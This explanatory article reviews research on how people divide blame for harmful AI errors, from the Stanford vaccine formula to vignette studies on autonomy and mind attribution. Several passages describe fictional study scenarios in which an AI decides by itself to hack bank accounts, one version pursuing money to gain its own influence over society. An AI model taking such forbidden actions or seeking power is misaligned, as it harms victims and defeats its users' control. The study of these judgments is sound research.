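# How people divide blame between AI systems and their developers after harmful errors

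## What blame is and how studies measure it

Blame here means a judgment that an agent is at fault for a harm. When an AI system causes harm, people can blame the system, the people and companies that built it, the organisation that put it into service, the person who was using it, or the person it harmed. Psychologists study how people divide blame among these parties, mostly by giving volunteers short written stories and asking who was at fault. Philosophers ask who deserves the blame and whether, for some harms, nobody does. Courts have to decide who pays.

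### The Stanford vaccine case

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used an algorithm to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. According to Michigan Public's *Stanford Apologizes After Vaccine Allocation Leaves Out Nearly All Medical Residents* (2020), Stanford had more than 1,300 residents (doctors in training), many of whom regularly treated COVID patients, but the list included only seven of them. The chief residents complained that the list included senior faculty who had worked from home since March.

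The algorithm was a scoring formula. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, it gave staff up to 3.48 points based on their age, their job and guidelines from the California Department of Public Health. Residents ranked lower because they apparently had no assigned work location and most of them were young.

About a hundred residents and fellows protested. Tim Morrison, director of the ambulatory care team, told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020). *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) recounts that the leadership attributed the oversight to "very complex algorithms".

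Stanford's vaccine formula was fairly simple and barely AI. Ross and Brodwin (2020) point out in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* that it involved no machine learning. People wrote the rules and a computer applied them. The AI Incident Database files it under machine learning, which looks like a mistake. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, described it in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) as a set of rules "codified into numbers". One neurology resident told reporters that people had made the algorithm and reviewed its results several times, so those who approved the decisions were responsible. The leaders then took "complete responsibility". By the following Monday night, more than 600 residents and fellows had received the vaccine, and individual departments were choosing who came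 first, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*.

Someone who wanted to divide the blame for this would have several candidates:

- The AI system, in this case the scoring formula.
- The developer, meaning those who built the system. Some researchers ask separately about the programmers and the company they work for.
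- The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system into service. Stanford was both developer and deployer. Often these are different companies: Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model.
- The user, who instructs or operates the system. At Stanford this would be whoever ran the formula and accepted the list that came out.
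- The victim. Blaming the residents would be perverse, but it is less far-fetched to blame someone who fell for a scam after ignoring the warning signs.
- The government, which issued some of the guidelines that went into the score and which could have regulated tools of this kind.

Researchers choose which parties to list, and participants cannot blame a party that is not listed. Joo's participants divided responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Nguyen and colleagues offered the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The results of the two studies are hard to compare directly because Joo's list left out the user and Nguyen's left out the government.

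### Blame and the judgments close to it

People use "responsible" and "at fault" to mean several different things, which a hypothetical case in Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) helps to separate. A young man has a blood test at a hospital. A predictive algorithm analyses the results and suggests that he is healthy, so he goes home. Six weeks later, he dies of cardiac arrest. The algorithm did not factor in his family history, which included many early cardiac deaths.

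In a more detailed version of the case, the family history was in the man's file, and the hospital had wrongly told its doctors that the algorithm read the whole file. A manager in the purchasing office had learned from the developer that it didn't, but had forgotten to pass this on.

The algorithm's output and the doctor's decision to send the man home both helped to cause the death. The decision was wrong, but many people would blame the manager rather than the doctor, who had good grounds for trusting the result. Yet forgetting to pass on a message is probably not a crime, so the manager may be to blame without being punishable in court. The family would most likely claim compensation from the hospital, because employers commonly have to pay for the negligence of their staff, and the hospital could be liable even if its directors had done nothing blameworthy. The algorithm itself cannot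 be liable. Nguyen and colleagues note that under current American law an AI system is not a legal person and can neither be a defendant nor compensate anyone.

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) argue that wrongness is a judgment about an action, while blame is a judgment about whoever did it. Blame also needs warrant, meaning that the blamer must be able to give reasons for it. People can call something wrong without being able to explain why, but it would be odd to insist that a person deserves blame and then offer no reason.

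Anger also differs from blame. Malle and colleagues observe that people can be angry at the weather, or at a pain in the leg, without blaming anyone. According to Joo, some of the Stanford protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". The chant alone does not show whether they blamed the algorithm or were only angry at it, as people get angry at a broken lift.

Philosophers disagree about whether blame is a judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Hieronymi, who thinks blame is mainly a judgment, with Wallace, who thinks it is mainly an emotion. Experimenters who ask participants to rate blame on a numerical scale are in practice treating it as a judgment, as Hieronymi does.

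It also matters whether a study asks about "blame" or "responsibility". Malle and colleagues leave "responsibility" out of their theory because they find it hopelessly ambiguous. Researchers have used it to mean causing something, having a duty, acting intentionally or simply being to blame. They also report that facts such as intention, foreseeability and justification affect ratings of responsibility less than ratings of blame. A study that asks who is "responsible" for an AI failure may therefore miss a difference that a question about blame would detect.

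### The Path Model of Blame

Malle and colleagues also describe how people get from a bad event to a judgment of blame. Their account, the Path Model, splits into two branches partway through.

Blame begins when someone notices that an event has broken a norm, and noticing this takes little effort. In the Stanford case, the norm was roughly that staff exposed to the virus should get the vaccine before staff who were not.

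The observer then asks whether an agent caused the event. If none did, the observer may be sad or angry but has no one to blame. The agent must also be eligible for moral judgment, which means that the norm applies to it and that it can understand norms, remember them and adjust its behaviour to them. Infants lack these abilities, so people blame them much less than adults, or not at all.

The next step is to judge whether the agent acted intentionally, and the process branches depending on the answer. People ordinarily think of an intentional act as involving a desire for some result, a belief that the act will bring it about, an intention, the skill to carry it out and an awareness of doing so. They rarely check these one by one, and usually recognise an intentional act at a glance.

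If the act was intentional, the observer looks at the agent's reasons. A good reason, such as self-defence, can bring blame close to zero, while a selfish or vengeful one adds to it.

If the event was unintentional, the observer no longer considers the agent's reasons, but whether the agent should have prevented the event (obligation) and could have done so (capacity). Capacity covers both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. People blame an agent for an accident only if they think the agent had both the duty and the ability to prevent it. Malle and colleagues admit that direct evidence about obligation is sparse, because most experimenters write stories in which the duty is obvious.

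Their own laboratory tested the model in two main ways. In one set of experiments, participants read about bad events and could ask for any information they needed to decide who or what was to blame. They tended to ask first about the cause, then about intention, and then, for intentional acts, about reasons. When the experimenters offered the information instead, participants were quickest to accept the kind the model predicts, even when they had only two seconds to respond.

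The second test concerned the model's fork between accidental and intentional harm. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, and gave a first judgment of blame. Most people assume this was an accident, so participants who then learned Eric's reason for doing it had to move from one branch to the other. They took longer to revise their judgment than those who learned whether he could have prevented it. The model also has some support from outside the laboratory. Nguyen and colleagues found that yes-or-no questions based on its factors could predict which party mock jurors would find more at fault in harms involving generative AI.

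### Applying the model to a developer and to a machine

Stanford's leaders are a good test case because they were responsible for both building and using the formula. Laurence Katznelson, an associate dean, told the protesters that "it was no one's malicious fault, but it was a bad outcome", according to The Washington Post's *Stanford apologizes for coronavirus vaccine plan that left out many front-line doctors* (2020). In the Path Model, his statement concerns only intention. It puts the leaders on the unintentional branch, where they can still receive plenty of blame.

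Their obligation is hard to dispute, because a hospital that rations vaccine among its staff has a duty to do it sensibly. The reporting also suggests that they had the capacity to prevent the error, which undercuts the excuse of "very complex algorithms." That excuse depends on nobody having been able to foresee what the formula would do. Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that Stanford could have emailed the tool to its staff, asked them to enter their job, age and level of training, and quickly seen how few residents would get a dose.

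The chief residents wrote that, as they understood it, the error was discovered on the Tuesday and the hospital decided not to revise the scheme before releasing it. The first doses went out that Friday. The leaders later conceded that they should have acted faster. If the residents were right, the last part of the episode belongs on the intentional branch, because leaving a known error in place is a choice and people would want to hear the reason for it.

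The formula fits the model much less well. It helped to cause the outcome, but it could not understand a norm, so it was not an eligible agent, and a strict user of the model would stop there. The later steps fit even less well. The formula had no desires or beliefs from which to form an intention. It had numerical weights, which are not reasons in the way a person's reasons are. Its designers gave it a task, which is not the same as a duty. It also could not have done anything else with the inputs it received, since computers, as Beam said, "do exactly what you tell them to do".

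A chatbot is a harder case because it can state the relevant norm, give what look like reasons for an answer, and change the answer when a user objects. This may or may not amount to understanding, but it gives an observer some evidence at steps where a scoring formula provides none.

How much people blame an AI therefore depends largely on how much of a mind they see in it. Psychologists call this mind attribution and measure it on two dimensions. Perceived agency is how far people think the AI can plan, intend and be aware of what is happening. Perceived experience is how far they think it can feel. Agency corresponds fairly closely to intention and foresight in the model of blame. Experience has no obvious place in the model, although Joo argues that an agent needs some social and emotional ability to understand how its actions affect other people.

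### A less orderly account

Not all psychologists think people follow the evidence in this way. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) proposes that people react to a harmful event at once, and that a bad first impression leads them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. An earlier paper, *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), found that people more often named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident when he was rushing to hide cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary gift for his parents. Malle and colleagues reply that readers may have assumed the man with the cocaine drove faster or less carefully, an assumption the study did not measure. If Alicke is right, people who already distrust a technology company will tend to judge it negligent when its AI causes harm, and better information about the accident may not change their judgement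 much.

### How a vignette experiment works

Most of the evidence on blame and AI comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short story and answer questions about it. The researcher writes two or more versions of the story that differ in one detail, randomly assigns participants to a version, and asks everyone the same questions. If the groups differ in how much they blame someone, the changed detail is the likely reason.

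In Joo's second study, for example, participants read about a university that used an AI to set the order in which its medical workers got the COVID-19 vaccine, a scenario that closely resembles the Stanford case. One version gave the AI no personality. In the other, it was called Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old male who likes coffee, has a dog and whose favourite movie is Star Wars. The real event couldn't provide this comparison because it happened only once, with an unnamed formula. Joo also asked participants how much of a mind they thought the AI had, to check that the description had worked.

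The drawback is that these studies are somewhat removed from real reactions. The Stanford residents were angry, and their own health was at stake. Participants in a blame study are usually paid volunteers reading about strangers, and Malle and colleagues mention them as an example of people who assign blame without feeling anger. Someone who blames a colleague in public may have to defend the accusation, and may turn out to have accused someone innocent, but participants who give anonymous ratings face neither risk. Their ratings record private judgments and are weak evidence of who would go on to protest or sue.

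Vignettes also simplify the facts. Much of the argument about the Stanford leaders was over what they knew on the Tuesday. The writer of a vignette can settle such a point or leave it out, but participants will still think about what was left out. Malle and colleagues describe them as "inferentially hyperactive", meaning that they search whatever they have been told for clues about causes, motives and precautions. Two groups may therefore judge slightly different accidents, even though the researcher meant to change only the AI's name.

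How much blame participants assign can also depend on whether they see one version of a case or several. Malle and colleagues describe a study by Janice Nadler in which a wrongdoer's character affected blame when each participant read about only one person. The effect disappeared when participants could compare people of good and bad character who had caused the same harm.

*Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation* (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015) reviews five decades of research on how people judge causes and blame. Most of the studies sampled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Alicke and colleagues add that East Asians tend to explain behaviour by the situation more than Americans do, which could plausibly affect how much blame any one party receives.

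### Shares and separate ratings

Researchers measure blame in two main ways. In a fixed-sum allocation, participants divide 100 percent among the parties. In Joo's first study, for example, participants decided what percentage of responsibility each of the four parties should bear. In an independent rating, participants judge each party on its own scale, so they can blame everyone heavily or nobody at all. In Joo's second study, participants rated how much each party was "at fault", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much).

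The same opinions can look quite different as separate ratings and as shares of blame. Suppose a participant judges a harmful error by a company's AI system on scales from 0 to 10. When the system is a nameless program, she rates the company 8, the programmers 8 and the AI 0. When the system has a name and a personality, she still rates the company and the programmers 8, but gives the AI 4. If she had to turn these ratings into shares in the same proportions, the AI's share would rise from 0% to 20%, and the company's and the programmers' shares would each fall from 50% to 40%, even though their ratings had not changed.

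| Party | Nameless program: rating | Nameless program: share | Named program: rating | Named program: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 8 | 50% | 8 | 40% |
| Programmers | 8 | 50% | 8 | 40% |
| AI system | 0 | 0% | 4 | 20% |

Her opinion of the company has not changed. But a researcher who saw only the shares would see the company's drop by ten points and the AI's rise by twenty, and might conclude that the AI had drawn blame away from the company. Such a shift is called blame displacement. It may well happen, but a fixed-sum allocation cannot establish it on its own, because when one share rises, the others must fall in total. In Joo's first study, participants who gave more responsibility to the programmer tended to give less to the government, with a correlation of −0.62 (−1 would be a perfect trade-off), but some of that correlation must come from the fixed total.

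Shares also don't show how much blame a participant assigned in total. Someone who rates the company 2, the programmers 2 and the AI 1 has the same shares as the participant in the table (40, 40 and 20 percent), even though she thinks none of them deserves much blame.

If a participant gives both the deployer and the user the maximum rating, separate ratings don't show which of them should pay more, and an American jury dividing up fault may have to decide that. Shares suit the jury's question, but separate ratings are the better guide to whether a company would face less blame if its product seemed more human. Joo switched from shares to separate ratings between the first and second studies to avoid the bias that a forced division can introduce, which affects how far the two studies' results on the company can be compared. The wording also changed, from "responsibility" to "fault", so the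 format may not account for all of the difference.

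## How autonomous the AI seems

Stanford's vaccine formula only followed rules its designers had written down. With many newer AI systems, a user can set a goal and leave the system to find the steps, some of which the user might never have approved. Perceived autonomy is the degree to which people see an AI as choosing its own goals, or its own means to a goal, without outside control. If people think a person made the harmful decision and the machine only carried it out, they have an obvious person to blame. They may blame the machine, the person who let it decide, or both if they think the decision was the machine's.

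### Autonomy, ability and mind

Autonomy, the extent to which something chooses its own actions, is different from ability, unpredictability and having a mind. A calculator does sums faster than any person but chooses nothing, while a robot vacuum cleaner picks its own route around a flat and can do little else. An old car may start on some mornings and not on others, but nobody thinks it decides whether to start. Autonomy is harder to distinguish from having a mind, because planning is part of what psychologists mean by perceived agency. Still, a soldier under strict orders has a complete human mind but very little say in what to do next.

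Dawtry and Callan (2024) point out in *Hazardous machinery* that it takes expertise to understand why a robot behaves as it does, so most people judge a robot's autonomy by impression. They cite earlier research in which people credited robots with more agency when the robots behaved unpredictably, presumably to make sense of them.

Researchers also use "agency" to mean different things. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, write about "AI agency" but vary only the AI's freedom to set goals and means, so their results are about perceived autonomy. Dawtry and Callan use "agency" for mental capacities such as self-control and planning, which belong to mind attribution.

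### Who decided to hack the bank

Carro and Lagnado's participants read that a powerful AI, used by millions of people, had hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, costing the bank and its clients millions of dollars. A user had asked the AI to "generate money quickly", without mentioning banks or crime. The AI looked at various options and decided by itself that hacking was the best one.

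Fifty people took part in the first study. Like the participants in the later studies, they came from the UK and the US. They rated the user and the AI on separate scales from 0 to 100. On average, they blamed the AI more than the user (78 against 45) and thought it had done more to cause the losses (80 against 42) and had been better able to foresee them (68 against 38).

This result alone is weak evidence about autonomy, because the AI also acted last and broke the law, while Brown had only made a vague request. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, 26% of the explanations mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy, 18% broken norms, and only 6% what the AI was capable of.

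In the second study, Carro and Lagnado varied whether Brown or the AI chose the goal and the means. In one version, Brown chose both, telling the AI to get money by infiltrating accounts at the bank. Another version repeated the vague request. In the last, he asked for nothing. He told the AI about his political projects and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI inferred that money would increase its own influence on society and tried to get some. Each participant read one version. Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159 people, although the group sizes they give (54, 56 and 52) add up to 162.

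| Version of the story | Blame: user | Blame: AI | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Foresight: user | Foresight: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | 82 | 62 | 81 | 52 |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 42 | 69 |
| AI sets the goal and decides to hack | 49 | 73 | 48 | 78 | 41 | 69 |

Participants blamed the AI about 27 points more, and the user about 37 points less, when the AI chose hacking as the means than when the user ordered it. The AI hacked the same accounts in both versions, and participants gave similar estimates of the chance that the losses would have happened without it, about 21 out of 100 when the user ordered the hack and 19 when the AI chose it. The extra blame therefore did not come from a belief that the AI had made more of a difference.

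Participants rated the AI 17 points higher for foresight when it chose the means, though nothing in the story gave it more information. Perhaps they assumed that a system able to pick a plan must understand its consequences. Alicke's account, in which blame affects how people interpret the evidence, would also predict the higher ratings.

Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the scores, though the AI's score should have risen again if more autonomy always meant more blame. No difference between the second and third rows is statistically significant, but with just over 50 people per group, the study could have missed a difference of about ten points. A likely explanation is that people care about who made the decision that broke the law, and the AI made that decision in both versions.

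Blame for Brown stayed at 49 even when he had only talked about his hopes, which is harder to explain. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people keep holding a human responsible if that human seems to have even a little control over the system. Another possibility is that participants who are unsure how to use a scale from 0 to 100 pick a number near the middle.

### When the human takes the orders

Carro and Lagnado's third study swapped the roles. In one version, an AI told Brown to get money by infiltrating the bank, and he did. In the other, it told him only to generate money quickly, and he came up with the hacking himself. Another 160 people took part. Together with the second study, this gives a blame rating for a human and for an AI in each of four roles:

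| What the agent did | Human | AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the other to hack the bank | 87 | 57 | 29 |
| Hacked the bank on the other's orders | 87 | 47 | 40 |
| Asked the other only for money | 50 | 26 | 24 |
| Decided to hack the bank and did it | 94 | 74 | 20 |

People blamed the human more than the AI in every role. The gap was smallest when the agent had thought of the hacking itself, with blame scores of 94 for the human and 74 for the AI. When the agent had followed an order, the human's score was only slightly lower, at 87, but the AI's dropped to 47, making the gap twice as large.

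Carro and Lagnado explain this by a person's ability to refuse. Someone who robs a bank because a chatbot told him to could have said no, so his obedience suggests that he wanted the robbery too. An AI that obeys seems only to have done what it was made to do. They contrast their result with an experiment by Cheung and colleagues in which both parties were human, and participants generally saw the person who carried out the act as its actual cause. When an AI carried out the act, participants instead saw the person who gave the order as the cause.

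Carro and Lagnado also propose an explanation based on causal strength, meaning how reliably one step in a chain leads to the next. People tend to judge agents more leniently the further they are from the harm, but less so when each step reliably leads to the next. An AI that only executes commands is a reliable step, like the trigger of a gun, so people can easily trace the harm back through it. An AI that could have met a vague request in many ways is a less reliable step, so more of the blame stays with the AI.

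The comparison between human and AI is less secure than the table suggests. Each row combines two experiments, so participants were not randomly assigned to judge a human or an AI in the same role, and those in the second experiment were on average seven years older. The wording also differs. Brown is "a malicious user" when he orders the hack but "a user" when he makes the vague request, and the AI that orders him to hack is a "rogue AI system". These adjectives may account for some of the blame. The swapped stories are also rather strange, since the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, and it is hard to know how participants interpreted that.

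### Blame for accidents

In most harmful errors, no human or machine decides to do harm. Dawtry and Callan studied such accidents. In one of their stories, a worker at a car plant was repairing a conveyor belt when a sharp metal rod impaled their shoulder. Half of the time, "an autonomous fabrication robot" was moving the rod along the line, and the other half of the time "a fabrication machine" was, with everything else the same.

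Dawtry and Callan wrote 24 stories in which a robot or a machine did a job such as surgery or cleaning. Each of 145 participants read eight of them, four with a robot and four with a machine. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the robots 0.29 points higher than the machines for blame and 0.27 points higher for agency. In a second study with 143 new participants, the differences were similar, at 0.35 for blame and 0.30 for agency.

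These effects are small, about a twentieth of the scale's length, but changing the label was enough to produce them. Every robot is a machine, so both versions of a story could describe the same device. Dawtry and Callan think the label may work like a stereotype, leading people to automatically assume that an "autonomous robot" has some humanlike qualities. Statistically, the extra perceived agency accounted for roughly half of the extra blame. Perceived experience could not account for any of it, because participants thought robots and machines were equally unable to feel.

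These results warrant some caution. Dawtry and Callan did not test whether blame could also influence perceived agency, because they thought earlier research made that unlikely. Participants read about both robots and machines, so they may have noticed the contrast. The blame score in these two studies also included a question about whether the device caused the accident, which mixes blame with causal responsibility.

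Their third study avoided these last two problems. In it, 282 people read about an armed military robot. Some read that it had advanced sensors, could recognise people and track targets well, and needed less human oversight, while others read about a more basic robot. All then read that the robot had fired its machine gun during a raid, in circumstances that were "not fully clear", and that a civilian girl later died. On average, participants rated the advanced robot's blame at 3.53 out of 7 and the basic robot's at 2.95. Both scores are below the midpoint, so the average participant was disinclined to blame either robot. The two robots also differed in ability as well as autonomy, so the results don't show which of these affected blame.

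*Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, a press release from NC State, reports that people are likely to blame a robot, but only if they believe it is autonomous. The release describes an experiment in which 164 people considered accidents at work.

Dawtry and Callan also asked about blame for the humans in charge. The health and safety manager got the same blame whether a robot or a machine had moved the rod. In the military story, the commanding officer's blame score was 5.03 with the basic robot and 5.02 with the advanced one, and the operator's score barely changed. The robot's autonomy slightly increased the blame it received without reducing the blame on the people supervising it.

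This looks at odds with the bank story, where the user's blame fell by 37 points. But Brown ordered a crime in one version of that story and asked for money in the other, while the safety manager had the same duty to the workers whatever was moving the rod. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that people blamed drivers and soldiers who caused harm themselves more than they blamed those who had left the driving or fighting to an autonomous machine. As in the bank story, this may be because the person's own part changed.

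### AI that only gives warnings

People assign some responsibility even to an AI with little independence. *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) tested a driving assistant that could only warn the driver, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. Each of the 746 participants read one version of a story in which the car either crashed or did not. The assistant was either working or out of action (because of an electrical wiring problem, according to PsyPost's *Held responsible yet mere tools*). Participants then rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver was responsible and that the assistant was.

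After a crash, participants rated a working AI assistant 47 points more responsible than a broken one, and they rated the driver 28 points less responsible when the assistant worked. Ratings of blame followed the same pattern. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. Participants consistently described the AI as a tool, even while giving it some of the responsibility.

The 47-point increase took the average participant from clearly denying that the AI was responsible for the crash to being, at best, neutral about it. When the assistant was broken, its average rating was 143 points below the driver's. The driver's rating could not exceed 100, so the assistant's could not exceed −43, and adding 47 points brings it to about 4 at most.

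Participants gave the AI assistant much more credit when there was no crash. Its rating was then 137 points higher if it was working than if it was not, and participants held it about as responsible for the good outcome as the driver. Longin and colleagues compare this to how people judge human advisers, who tend to be seen as more in control when things turn out well. The assistant could only warn the driver, and a crash depended on what the driver did next, so it is reasonable enough to credit the assistant for a useful warning and not blame it much for one that failed to help.

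In a follow-up study, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI in the crash story with an ordinary mechanical warning system and asked 194 people to judge it. Participants held a working system no more responsible than a broken one, and if anything rated it 14 points less responsible. This is good evidence that calling the device AI made people more willing to hold it responsible.

There is less evidence that AI relieved the driver of responsibility in a way an ordinary warning would not. The driver's rating fell by 28 points when the AI was working, but it also fell by 17 points when the mechanical system was working. Longin and colleagues found no effect of the mechanical system in their main statistical model, but their simpler estimate of the drop ranges from about 6 to 29 points, which would mean it was real. As with the role swap, the two devices were tested in separate experiments.

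It is also unclear whether autonomy explains the result. The assistant's only choice was perhaps when to warn, and the mechanical system also gave warnings. Longin and colleagues suspect that people read some intention into anything that runs on AI. The word "AI" may lead people to assume more independence than the story describes, as the words "autonomous robot" seem to do.

### Autonomy or broken norms

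Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) offer a simpler account in *Who's to Blame?*, arguing that people blame whoever broke a norm, whether human or machine. Their three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. Participants blamed those who had broken a norm more than those who had kept to it, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. In the third study, blame for one party also reduced blame for the other, regardless of which was the machine. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

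Carro and Lagnado's figures agree with Meier and colleagues about the effect of breaking a norm, though the two seem to conflict because, in Carro and Lagnado's role swap, the AI scored 20 points lower than the human for the same decision to hack a bank. A human who merely asked for money scored 50, and one who decided to hack the bank scored 94, a difference of 44 points. The AI's scores were 26 and 74, a difference of 48. Breaking the law therefore raised the AI's score about as much as the human's, but from a lower starting level. The comparison is rough, since the agent that broke the law also carried out the harm.

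Broken norms explain the change in the user's blame very well, but not the change in the AI's. Brown, the user, received a blame score of 87 when he ordered a crime and 50 when he did not. The AI committed the same crime in both versions, but it scored 47 when it was following orders and 74 when it was not. If people simply blamed whoever broke the law, the AI's two scores should have been the same.

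The two accounts are compatible if the norms people apply to a machine depend on how autonomous it seems. People expect a tool to do what its user tells it to do. When Brown ordered the hack, the AI broke the law but met that standard, and people put most of the blame on Brown. When the AI chose the hack itself, people judged it more as they would judge a person. In the terms of Malle and colleagues' Path Model, it came closer to being an eligible agent. Meier and colleagues could not have detected this difference because all of their machines acted autonomously, and their conclusion is explicitly about machines that people see as autonomous actors.

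The same idea might explain the factory accidents. Dawtry and Callan never described the robot as breaking a rule, but people may expect an autonomous robot, but not a machine, to watch out for a worker nearby. In that case, the label gave the device a duty it had failed to carry out, without making the accident any worse. This is speculation, because Dawtry and Callan did not ask what participants thought the robot should have done.

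Autonomous machines probably don't face exactly the same norms as people, though. Dawtry and Callan cite experiments on moral dilemmas in which people blamed robots more than humans for not taking the utilitarian option, such as sacrificing one person to save several. If that is right, people expect robots to be more willing than humans to make such a sacrifice. Meier and colleagues' stories were about norms that apply to both robots and humans, and may not have included a case where the expectations differ.

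### What else changes with autonomy

It is difficult to make an AI more autonomous in a story without also changing other things, such as how much control people have over it. In an experiment from *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 260 participants read about a hospital AI that gave a patient too low a priority, after which the patient died. A nurse either had to approve the AI's decisions, could step in if necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The AI's responsibility rating was practically the same in all three cases, but the ratings of the nurse, the hospital's IT staff and its board changed when the nurse lost control. The effect on the nurse's rating was very large.

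The AI made the same mistake each time, and the only difference was whether someone could have caught it. The bank studies varied who chose the harmful act, and this did change how much people blamed the AI. It seems that supervision mainly affects how people judge the humans, while the AI's own choices affect how they judge the AI. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* found a similar effect of supervision, with people assigning more responsibility to a human who in theory could have taken control from an AI, even when there was no time to do it.

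The effect of autonomy can also be confused with the effect of being near to the harm. In Carro and Lagnado's first study, the AI was both the more autonomous party and the one that touched the bank's accounts, so either fact could explain its higher blame score. Their second study deals with this fairly well, because the AI's blame changed between versions even though it was equally near to the harm in all of them. Nearness probably still matters to some extent. When they later split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, the tool got somewhat more blame if the user had not ordered the hack.

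The second study does not separate the AI's autonomy from the user's norm violation. When Brown left the choice of means to the AI, he also stopped asking for a crime, so his lower score could reflect either change. A better test would have Brown say in both versions that he wanted money and did not care whether it was legal, but specify the bank in only one.

Intention is the hardest factor to separate from autonomy, because an AI that chooses to hack a bank can hardly do so unintentionally. Carro and Lagnado note that in all three versions of the second study, participants saw whichever party acted knowingly, on purpose and without outside constraint as the greater cause, a description that covers both intention and autonomy.

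To separate the effect of autonomy from that of intention, a researcher would need an AI that chose its own means in good faith and did harm by mistake. For example, a user might ask an AI to cut his household bills, and the AI might cancel a payment without recognising it as his home insurance. Such a case is also much closer to the errors that people and companies are likely to face. Dawtry and Callan's accidents are the closest example here, and in their label studies autonomy added only about 5% of the scale to the robot's blame, compared with 27% in the bank story. But a label suggests autonomy much less strongly than a paragraph about who decided what, so the smaller effect may not be due to the lack of intention.

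## Seeing a mind in the AI

If an AI cancels a payment without recognising it as its user's home insurance, the user has some reason to treat the loss as an accident. He has less reason if the AI recognised the payment and cancelled it anyway. Criminal lawyers make the same distinction for people, and use the term *mens rea* for guilty states of mind such as intention, knowledge and recklessness. A person is reckless in this sense if they know that an act carries a serious risk and do it anyway.

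Anyone who calls a machine reckless has to decide whether it can know things. Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, point out that it makes little sense to say a toaster should have known better than to start a fire. They also doubt that a toddler can be reckless, although a teenager playing with matches can be.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating language models as human, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". For this to work, people would have to blame an AI more, and the company less, when the AI seems to have a mind. There is fairly good evidence that the AI gets more blame, but much weaker evidence that the company gets less.

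### Robots on a potato farm

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, compared how people judge a robot, a person and a company. In the study, 513 American participants read about a farming firm that had put "Jarvis" in charge of its potato fields. Jarvis was either an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. In every version, Jarvis used a new fertiliser that polluted the groundwater. In half of the versions, participants read that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in the other half that Jarvis did not. In some versions, the season was dry and many local people became seriously ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody did. Each participant read one of the twelve versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the act was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

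Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution affected blame far more than whether Jarvis was a robot, a person or a company. Knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame not explained by the other factors, while the type of agent explained about 4%. Participants thought the act was about equally wrong whichever agent did it. In most versions, they blamed the robot somewhat less than the person or the company, but when the robot knew about the pollution, its average blame score was still above the midpoint of the scale.

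Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people mean it literally when they say that a robot knew something. They asked participants how much they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that he "knew" (in quotation marks), that he had information about it, and that he was aware of it. If participants were speaking loosely, they should have preferred the more cautious wordings for the robot. They showed no such preference, so Stuart and Kneer conclude that people really attribute knowledge to robots.

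This conclusion goes a little too far. Half of the participants had just read the words "Jarvis knows this", so to disagree they would have had to contradict the story. They also rated each statement separately, without having to pick the best one. Wording like "knows" can affect the results a lot. In *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots*, participants at first attributed more intention to a human when the consequences of an act were bad than when they were good. When the researchers removed the mental language from the stories, participants attributed more intention to both the human and the robot when the consequences were good.

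Kneer and Stuart's other experiment is better evidence, because participants did not simply accept what they read. The 347 participants, again in the United States, read about the same farm, but Jarvis was always a robot and was always aware of a 20% chance that the fertiliser would pollute the groundwater. Kneer and Stuart varied its abilities:

- The simple robot had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. It could barely interact with people.
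- The intermediate robot also had the concepts of pollution and human health. It could hold a conversation, and it formed hypotheses about what people were thinking and tested them, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind.
- The advanced robot could do all this and also had something like emotions. It had learned "distress", for example, from having a low battery or an overheated motor.

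Participants were much less willing to say the simple robot knew it was putting people's health at risk than the other two, and they blamed it less. They gave the intermediate and advanced robots similar scores, so the quasi-emotions made no difference. They rated all three robots' actions about equally wrong. Kneer and Stuart find this curious, since it allows for a wrong act that nobody is to blame for, but it fits Malle and colleagues' distinction between wrongness and blame.

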